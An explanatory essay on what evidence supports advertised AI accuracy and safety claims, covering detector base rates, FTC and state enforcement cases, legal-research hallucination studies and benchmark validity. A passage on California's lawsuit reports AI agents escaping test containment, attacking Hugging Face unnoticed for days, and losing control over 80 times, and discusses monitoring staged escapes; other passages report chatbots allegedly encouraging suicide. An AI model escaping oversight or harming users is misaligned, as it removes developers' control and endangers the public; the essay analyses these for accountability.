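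The calculation assumes that the test texts are a random sample of the texts customers will check. A bigger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for a mismatch between the test texts and the customers' texts. A company could test the detector on 100,000 student essays, get a very narrow interval, and still know almost nothing about how the detector handles advertising copy.

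Even a correct figure can mislead someone who has to act on a flag. Suppose the detector is right on 98 percent of human texts and 98 percent of AI texts, and an editor runs it on 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are AI-written. It flags 98 of the 100 AI texts. It also flags 2 percent of the 900 human texts, which is 18. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

98 ÷ (98 + 18) ≈ 84 percent.

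Suppose a detector advertised as "98 percent accurate" catches 98 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written ones. If 10 in 100 submissions are AI-written, about one in six accused writers is innocent. If only 1 in 100 is AI-written, about two-thirds of the same detector's flags are wrong. Most readers would take "98 percent accurate" to mean that a flag is 98 percent likely to be right. An honest advertisement would give the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and explain that the reliability of a flag also depends on the share of submissions that are AI-written.

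### An error rate for hospital notes

A company needs far more test cases to support a claim about very rare errors. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the model made up, such as a drug allergy the patient doesn't have.

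Paxton's office said its investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Unlike the FTC in the Workado case, the office did not give a measured rate of its own.

The figure is hard to interpret without definitions. A rate per 100,000 summaries is very different from a rate per 100,000 sentences, because a summary may contain dozens of sentences. Someone also has to decide which errors are severe, since an invented allergy might delay treatment for one patient and make no difference to another.

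It would also take a very large study to support the claim. Suppose clinicians check n summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given rate with 95 percent confidence, the company needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent, and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

To support a claim that severe hallucinations occur in no more than 1 in 100,000 summaries, clinicians would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25,000 hours. A company could save time by having a second program pick out suspicious summaries for the clinicians, but then it would have to show how many hallucinations the second program misses.

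The settlement lasts five years and includes no fine. If Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure. It must also tell hospitals what kind of data it used to train the product, what the product is for, its known limitations, and how using or misusing it could harm patients. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It also objected to Paxton's announcement, saying the agreement did not mention the safety of its products.

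Because the company settled, nobody established the true rate. A hospital could still use the disclosures by having its own doctors check a few thousand summaries against the published definition and comparing the results with the advertised rate. Finding no errors in 3,000 summaries would rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000. That limit is a hundred times higher than the rate the company claimed, but it may be enough to decide whether to keep using the product.

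### From missing evidence to missing products

In September 2024, the FTC began Operation AI Comply, a coordinated series of actions, and accused DoNotPay of calling its software a "robot lawyer" without evidence that it matched a human lawyer. The law firm DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases from 2024 to May 2026. "AI washing" means exaggerating what a product's AI can do.

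In several of these cases, as in Workado's, the company had a real product but allegedly lacked evidence for its claims about it. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of advertising its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate support. A month later accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet the standard accessibility guidelines for people with disabilities.

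The FTC's November 2024 case against Evolv came closest to addressing a safety claim. Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, and the FTC alleged that it had falsely claimed the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. One scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv's claim covered both missed weapons and false alarms. A more sensitive setting catches more knives but also stops more students carrying laptops, so a school needs both error rates, measured at the setting it will use. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

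In the "Active Listening" case of May 2026, the FTC alleged that the advertised product did not exist. CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms told small businesses that an AI tool would detect relevant conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements, and that those people had consented. According to the complaints, the companies had neither voice data nor consent, and they bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. Under the proposed settlements, they would pay a total of $930,000, which the FTC plans to use for refunds.

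Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026) concludes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that a company has to support its claims even when the buyer is a sophisticated business. Some business buyers can run their own tests, but a local shop buying advertising has no practical way to check whether a vendor is analyzing voice data. The commissioners' argument in the Pfizer case about the cost of testing applies to that shop as much as to a household.

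The FTC also accused the two smaller firms of supplying CMG with the deceptive marketing material, which lawyers call providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. The agency had applied the same theory more broadly in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, but it withdrew the resulting order in December 2025. Its current leaders apparently still want to pursue firms that write false sales pitches, but they seem less willing to hold a toolmaker responsible for what customers could do with the tool.

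### When users say they are more productive

The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's review body, has applied similar reasoning to milder claims. In June 2025 it reviewed Microsoft's ads for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. The ads claimed that 67 percent of users said they were more productive over 6 weeks, 70 percent over 10 weeks and 75 percent over more than 10 weeks. The reviewers concluded that Microsoft's study measured whether people felt more productive, and recommended that the company drop the claim or make its basis clear. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

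The claim was about what users said, but a manager deciding whether to buy the software would probably take it as a promise that employees would get more done. The rising percentages don't show that they would, since people who found the assistant useless may have stopped using it or stopped answering the survey. To support the promise, a company would need a randomized trial that measured how much work employees finished, and how well, with and without the assistant.

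The same body reviewed an "AI-powered" baby monitor in December 2025, in a case summarized by the law firm Katten. The monitor contained an AI chip, which was enough to support the label. But in the maker's own tests, it was only about 89 percent accurate at detecting laughter and 78 percent at detecting crying. If the 78 percent is the share of cries detected, the monitor would miss more than one in five. It also worked only at certain distances and with the baby in the frame. The reviewers decided that the advertising could give parents unsupported assurances of safety, and recommended that the maker clearly disclose these limits.

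### What the states say OpenAI promised

The states suing OpenAI say the company openly promised safety, whereas the baby monitor's advertising only implied it. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits under their consumer protection laws. Their accounts of what happened are allegations, not court findings.

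Arkansas accuses OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that it had encouraged suicide, fed delusions, given bad medical advice and helped people plan violence (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). States suing OpenAI also say the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). The complaints blame the chatbot's design, alleging that its agreeable manner and imitation of compassion win users' trust (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

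Florida sued OpenAI in June. Its complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's parental control policy that reads "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. Texas sued on October 23, alleging that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect users. Texas also wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable, according to Smalley (2026) in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*.

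The number of lawsuits is weak evidence that the allegations are true, because the states have borrowed from one another's complaints. Texas's complaint attributes OpenAI's success to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", a phrase that also appears in the Florida Attorney General's earlier complaint.

The quoted statements also differ in how much they promise. "Built with safety in mind" describes the designers' intentions, and OpenAI could argue that it is too vague to need proof. In a policy about parental controls, though, a parent may reasonably take it to mean that the controls work. A statement that the company tests ChatGPT adequately is easier to check, because the company's records would show which tests it ran, what it found, and whether it released the product anyway.

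*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reprints OpenAI's reply, which pointed to age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders. "While no system can be perfect," the company said, it would keep working with experts on additional safeguards. It also told the Associated Press that its model for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It added that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

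These usage figures are weak evidence of safety. The average could be 15 minutes even if a small group of teenagers talked to the chatbot for hours every night, and the allegations are about users like them. The safeguards are more relevant, but their existence doesn't show that they work. Common Sense Media, which also tested the mental-health apps, said in October that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended.

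OpenAI introduced that version in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the October complaints may date from before then. If so, the improvements could persuade a court not to order major changes to the current product. But they would not make an earlier assurance true, just as a later trial can't support an earlier advertisement.

### Promises about the laboratory

California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, concerns statements about how OpenAI handles its models before release. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman about the incident and accused OpenAI of lacking reasonable controls.

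The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The complaint describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, which OpenAI says it learned of only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

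An OpenAI spokesperson says California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate. If other labs have given the same assurances and had the same problems, they may have misled people too.

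Calculating a failure rate from eighty incidents requires the total number of tests OpenAI ran. That total matters for a claim that escapes are rare, but much less for a claim of constant oversight, which a single attack that goes unnoticed for days would contradict. The case may therefore depend on OpenAI's exact wording. A promise to monitor its tests is compatible with an occasional miss, but a promise that its test environment can contain the models is much harder to defend after several escapes.

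A newer California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. They risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect.

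The title page of California's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not the new act. The act could still play a part, because a breach of another statute can support an unfair competition claim. The damage to Hugging Face probably fell well short of the act's definition of a catastrophe, but a false statement about following the company's safety framework could violate the act even without one.

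The act is more lenient than the FTC's rule in one respect, because it exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Under the FTC's rule, sincere belief doesn't excuse an unsupported factual claim. The difference may be small in practice, since a court would probably consider what the developer knew when deciding whether its statement was reasonable.

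The FTC is also investigating, and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The subpoenas let the FTC compare each company's public assurances with what the company knew when it gave them, but they do not mean that either company has broken the law.

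### What evidence could support "safe"?

No study can show that a general-purpose chatbot is safe without qualification, because people use it for too many things and it can fail in too many ways. A company can support narrower claims that name the harm, the users and the version of the product. It might say that the current version describes a suicide method in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations in which teenagers mention suicide.

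The rule for hallucinations applies here too. To support that claim, the company would need about 30,000 test conversations without a single failure. The conversations would have to differ in substance, because 30,000 variations on ten scripts reveal little more than the ten scripts do. They would also have to resemble real use and include conversations that last for hours and users who rephrase a request after the chatbot refuses. People outside the company should grade at least a sample of the answers, since the company has a strong interest in calling a borderline answer harmless.

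A very low failure rate can still mean many failures. If teenagers had 5 million such conversations a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 500 dangerous answers. The company could truthfully advertise the rate, but many parents who saw only the word "safe" would assume there were almost no dangerous answers.

None of this would show whether the chatbot makes suicide more or less likely. Among many users, some will kill themselves whatever the chatbot says, and some may be alive because it urged them to get help. The tragedies in the complaints can show how the product failed particular people, but not its overall effect. A trial that withheld all safeguards from some teenagers would be unethical, but a company could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart and compare how often serious problems arise with and without it. If the safeguard reduced those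 problems, the company could say so, which would be more useful to a parent than calling the chatbot "safe".

Assurances about testing should rest on evidence of how well the containment holds up under attack. A developer could hire outside specialists to try to break out of the test environment, and could secretly stage escapes to see how many its monitors catch and how quickly. Outsiders could then check a statement such as, for example, that monitors caught 48 of 50 staged escapes within ten minutes. The developer would need to update that statement as its models improve, because an environment that contains this year's model may not contain the next one.

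Lawsuits over safety statements may persuade companies to say less, because a detailed account of failures gives prosecutors material and a company that publishes nothing is harder to accuse of deception. California's act reduces this risk by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models, in addition to forbidding them to mislead. Where the law does not require companies to publish, courts should distinguish between a company that honestly reported a specific result and one that used the word "safe" to avoid reporting any.

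Some of the states also want OpenAI to prove safety before it may continue part of its work. Arkansas is asking a court to stop the company from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Experts could design tests of the safeguards, but they would have to agree on what counts as a pass. The state also wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. There is no accepted test for that, so the ban could last indefinitely if the court granted the request as written.

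## What must be shown before software is sold as a substitute for a lawyer?

American lawyers may advertise, but Rule 7.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids them to make false or misleading statements about themselves or their services. Most states base their own rules on the Model Rules. Rule 7.1 does not bind software companies, but a company that calls its product a lawyer is comparing it with people who have to follow the rule.

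### What lawyers may say about results and rivals

A true statement can break Rule 7.1. The law firm Stinson quotes the official comments, which treat a truthful statement as misleading if it will probably lead a reasonable person to a specific conclusion with no reasonable factual foundation. They also say that a report of past results misleads if it creates an unjustified expectation that other clients could get the same, whatever the facts of their cases. For example, if a lawyer once won $2 million for a client with a spinal injury and puts the figure on a billboard, someone with a sprained wrist may expect a similar amount. Under an earlier version of the rule, the North Carolina State Bar did not allow a lawyer to mention jury verdicts in letters to potential clients.

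An unsupported comparison with other lawyers may mislead if it is specific enough for a reasonable person to conclude that the lawyer could back it up, according to a comment in Maine's version of the Model Rule, *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 7.1*. "A firm that fights harder" would probably pass, while "we win 30 percent more custody cases than other firms" would need data. Before 2002 the Model Rule banned all comparisons that a lawyer could not support with facts. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 7.1. Communications Concerning a Lawyer’s Services* keeps that ban because it gives lawyers more specific guidance.

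India is much stricter. The Bar Council of India forbids advocates to advertise or solicit work, though they may list basic details on a website. This prevents misleading comparisons, but it also stops a lawyer with an excellent record from advertising it.

A lawyer must show a minimum of training and competence to get a license. Software has no equivalent license, so a company that claims its software is as good as a lawyer has to supply the evidence itself.

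### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold an online subscription, at one point for $36 every two months, and advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company promised that customers could sue anyone at the press of a button, get "ironclad" demand letters and "Generate Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time". Its website also credited the Los Angeles Times with the statement that the robot lawyer's work was astonishingly similar to that of human lawyers. A high-school student had written the statement for a section of the newspaper's website that publishes young people's work.

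The product did much less than a lawyer would. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but answered every entry with the same irrelevant message about updating profile settings. The product generated a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly. A lawyer would have asked whether there were witnesses or medical records, and when the assault happened, since the deadline for suing might be close.

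The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It also alleged that the company's employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of those features produced, and that the company had not hired or retained lawyers to do so. Finally, it alleged that none of the company's technology had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of federal and state law, or on applying that law to facts. This last allegation matters less than the others, because a company could build a good product without such training and prove by testing that it works.

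The agency called two other claims plainly false or misleading. DoNotPay advertised a tool that would find hundreds of kinds of legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address, but the tool could not do this. It also listed features that were sometimes unavailable, such as a residential lease generator. The company kept using the "robot lawyer" slogan after its chief executive promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 that it would stop.

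DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025, it had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, it may not claim that its service operates like a human lawyer, or make any claim about how well the service performs, unless it has adequate evidence when it makes the claim. The order covers every professional service the company might offer online, including accounting, medicine and psychology.

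No regulator has to approve that evidence before DoNotPay can use the slogan again. The standard is close to the one for health claims but omits the word "scientific". It requires objective tests by qualified people, using methods the legal profession accepts. DoNotPay must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints, for five years after an advertisement last runs.

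Legal practice has no single accepted test of good advice, so the order leaves DoNotPay to work out what evidence would satisfy it. Two advocacy groups wanted more certainty. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for compulsory warnings about inaccuracy, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after release. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, saying that the duty to have evidence before making a claim dealt with the conduct in the complaint. That is fair in an advertising case, but DoNotPay can still sell untested legal letters if it describes them honestly.

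### Research tools with "hallucination-free" citations

Unlike DoNotPay, which sold to people without lawyers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell AI tools to lawyers. The two companies dominate legal research in the United States, and they made narrower promises than DoNotPay did. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that its method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies' tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

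*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels.

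The Stanford-led researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They called an answer incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without citations. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. Another grader regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85 percent.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
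|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions. The specialized tools did better than this general chatbot of the time but still made many errors. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI overall, mainly because many of its answers were incomplete. Among complete answers, about 46 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated (17 of 37), against 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's (17 of 82).

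Many of the errors would be hard to notice. Westlaw's tool produced an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. For several other rulings, it gave the opposite of what the court had decided and linked to the real case. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that a different judge had decided, so the linked citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case existed.

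### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's library of practical guides, because the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports criticism that the study compared different kinds of product. Thomson Reuters said its product had not been used for its intended purpose and that Westlaw's tool was the right one to test. It then gave the researchers access, and they added Westlaw's results and rechecked every answer they had marked as a hallucination. The company had been right about the comparison, since Westlaw's tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI. But the tool also hallucinated about twice as often, partly because its longer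 answers left more room for mistakes.

Meanwhile, LexisNexis (2024) was using the original comparison to market Lexis+ AI, saying it gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the rival product. The figure was correct, and an independent team had measured it. But it could easily have misled a lawyer choosing between the companies' main research tools, because the rival product in the comparison was not that company's main research tool.

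LexisNexis objected that the researchers had defined hallucination too broadly, and said its own analysis had found a much lower rate. It said it had promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations. The advertisement also said lawyers could rely on the cited sources "with confidence", which a lawyer would reasonably take to mean that the sources support the answer.

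Thomson Reuters also disputed the 42 percent. Its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The company says it used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. That is a sound procedure, and both figures could be right, because the Stanford questions were deliberately hard. The Stanford researchers say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. But outsiders need to see the company's questions and grades before they can rely on its figure, which would still mean that about one answer in ten falls short.

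All these results are now out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool before the first paper appeared, and the researchers noticed answers changing even during the test. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), from an online journal on law and technology, finds that models have improved fairly consistently with each generation. A later article, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution with the study because it appears to cover older versions of the products. The 17 and 33 percent figures therefore should not be quoted as the error rate of a tool on sale in December 2026. General improvement in models does not prove a particular company's claim either, because that requires a test of the version the company sells.

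### A fair test of "as good as a lawyer"

The Stanford study compared research tools with one another and with GPT-4, not with lawyers, so even high scores could not have supported a claim of equivalence. A company that wants to make that claim must first choose which lawyers to compare its software with. If the software handles disputes between tenants and landlords, they should be lawyers who regularly take such cases, working with their usual research tools and for a normal fee. A corporate lawyer who has never handled an eviction would set too low a standard. Lawyers also vary, so the company would need several dozen, chosen at random from those who do this work and not from volunteers on its own staff.

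The test tasks should start with what a client would actually say. Real clients leave out important facts because they don't know what matters, whereas bar exam questions contain all the relevant facts and usually little else. The company could hire actors to play clients, each with a detailed story and instructions to reveal certain facts only when asked. One tenant might mention a broken boiler but not an eviction notice that arrived nine days ago. DoNotPay's chatbot would have failed such a test. In some cases the client should have no good claim, so that the software can get credit for advising against a lawsuit.

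Experienced lawyers would then grade the advice and documents without knowing who or what had produced them. Software often writes longer and tidier answers than a busy lawyer does, which could reveal the source, so an editor could put everything into the same format. Two people should grade each case separately. As with an app that works without a clinician, the company would also have to decide in advance how far apart the results could be and still count as equivalent.

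An average grade can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the software writes better letters than the lawyers do but misses a filing deadline in 2 percent of cases, against 0.5 percent for them. Among 10,000 customers, 200 would lose the chance to sue instead of 50. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.005)² ≈ 860 cases.

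That is more than four times the size of the Stanford test. A company could reduce the work by testing deadlines separately, on short cases written for that purpose. Either way, it should set a limit on severe errors that applies however well the software does elsewhere. If the software fails on deadlines, the claim that it is "as good as a lawyer" is false, although it may still write letters that lawyers rate highly.

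The test also has to reflect who will use the product. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in 17 of every 100 answers. A lawyer who reads the cited cases might catch 90 percent of these mistakes, leaving fewer than 2. A tenant who catches only 10 percent would act on about 15. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in a tool that helps lawyers with research and disastrous in one that replaces them. Lawyers also have a professional duty to check the work, while a customer who bought the software instead of hiring a lawyer has no one qualified to check it.

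People without legal training are also more likely to ask questions based on a mistaken idea of the law. Magesh and colleagues worried that models would accept such mistakes, but the tools were more accurate on their 22 false-assumption questions than on any other kind. This is encouraging, though the sample is small and legal experts wrote the questions. A company selling to the public should have ordinary people use the product and should grade what they send or file, including any mistakes they introduced or missed.

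### When the alternative is no lawyer

Software that is worse than a lawyer could still leave many customers better off, because they wouldn't hire a lawyer anyway. Someone owed $400 by a former landlord won't hire a lawyer who charges that much for an hour or two. Without the software, they will write the letter themselves or give up. The software can be worth using even for bigger sums. On a $5,000 claim, the extra 1.5-point risk of a missed deadline in the example above costs the customer $75 on average, which is probably much less than a lawyer's fee. If regulators allowed only software that matched a lawyer, these people would be protected from a flawed product but would have no help in its place.

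Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted for the DoNotPay case as a commissioner but had some sympathy with this view. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he doubted that aggressively enforcing "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if software gave accurate advice, or if a company honestly advertised a lesser service.

The argument is a good reason to let companies sell imperfect legal software, but it does not excuse calling the software a lawyer. DoNotPay warned customers against "iffy" letter templates and said that handling an assault claim alone might not be the best approach, then sold them a half-page form letter. It never told them that its letters were better than nothing. Customers who believed the slogan had less reason to look for a legal aid office or a law school clinic, where they might have gotten a real lawyer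 for free.

Software can also be worse than no help at all. A person who does nothing about a dispute can still see a lawyer next month, but one who signs a badly drafted settlement may have given up the claim for good. Ferguson similarly states that relying on DoNotPay's inadequate documents could have ruinous consequences. The people who could gain the most from these tools are also the least able to judge their quality. Magesh and colleagues add that if only rich law firms can afford to evaluate the tools, claims that AI will widen access to justice may be overstated.

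The claim that software is better than handling a case alone therefore needs its own evidence, which would be easier to collect than proof that the software is equivalent to a lawyer. A company could work with a small-claims court to randomly assign people without lawyers to use either its software or the court's free forms and instructions. After six months, researchers would compare how many people in each group filed correctly and on time, how much money they recovered, and how many ended up worse off than when they started. If the software group did better, the company could advertise that result to people who would otherwise go to court alone.

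## Does a high test score show that a product will help its users?

A company can put a language model through a thousand exam questions in an afternoon, while a trial that follows real customers takes weeks or months. It is tempting to advertise the test score and let buyers assume the benefit. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 percent of the questions on a medical licensing exam correctly. Someone with chest pain will be better off for consulting it only if several other things are also true:

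- The exam measures medical judgment, and not just skill at exam questions.
- The chatbot's judgment holds up on real cases, and does so reliably.
- People tell the chatbot what it needs to know, then understand its answer and act on it.
- They end up better off than if they had searched the web or gone straight to a doctor.

### What benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It examined their construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure. A "reasoning" test has poor construct validity if a model can pass it by remembering the answers.

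Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Sixteen percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's higher score was due to chance. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

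About 27 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that students can handle on paper, so a high score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Medical exams have a similar weakness when used to test a chatbot for patients, because they supply the relevant facts, as bar exams do.

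Researchers can check a benchmark partly by comparing it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest model for doing so, which treats each score roughly as

score = a × ability + error,

where a is how strongly the benchmark depends on an ability that it shares with related benchmarks. If several medical tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Their scores should also agree more closely with one another than with scores on, say, a history quiz. But agreement between tests is not enough to show that they predict anything outside the exam room. Three multiple-choice exams could agree partly because all three are multiple choice.

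### Right once, or right every time?

Most headline scores count how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often models are right every time. Its 544 prompts, in 136 families of four close variants, are simple tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran each prompt six times on each model. From the results, they estimated the model's chance of getting all four variants in a family right four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

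A model that answers a prompt correctly on five of its six tries scores 83 percent by the usual count. There are 15 ways to pick four of those six tries, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong answer, so the chance of four correct answers is

5 ÷ 15 ≈ 33 percent.

The consistency score for a family multiplies four such figures together, so small differences between models become large ones:

| Model, highest effort tested | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
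|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

These failures are easier to manage when they recur on the same prompts, because a company can find them before release and warn customers. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are of this kind, since its score hardly falls when it has to answer the same prompt four times (97.5 percent). Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model sometimes got right. A company's testers may miss these failures because the model can answer correctly in testing and then incorrectly for a customer.

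The figures overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original prompts right on a single try, which is lower than the best models' scores, and nobody asked them to do each task 16 times. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a health chatbot that only reads text would avoid many of these mistakes.

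A buyer should also ask how long the model was allowed to "think" during the test. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score was 80.5 percent at high effort but 63.1 percent at low effort. If a company advertises the score from the high setting but runs its product on the low one to save money, the score is evidence about a different setting from the one its customers use.

### Doctors against a simulated patient

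Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was evaluated on a task harder than an exam. The software has language models act as a panel of doctors who decide what to ask a patient and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early report on the project, describes the evaluation. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of a case and has to ask for everything else. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it, and every medical test has a price.

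The full study appeared in Science in October 2026. On 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83 percent of the time. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

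MAI-DxO's lead depended heavily on the comparison. On the complex cases, it fell from 61 points to 47 when the physicians could look things up. Syzov (2026) also notes in a Ukrainian news report that these physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such cases. Syzov adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that bought the system running on a weaker model might not get the 83 percent result.

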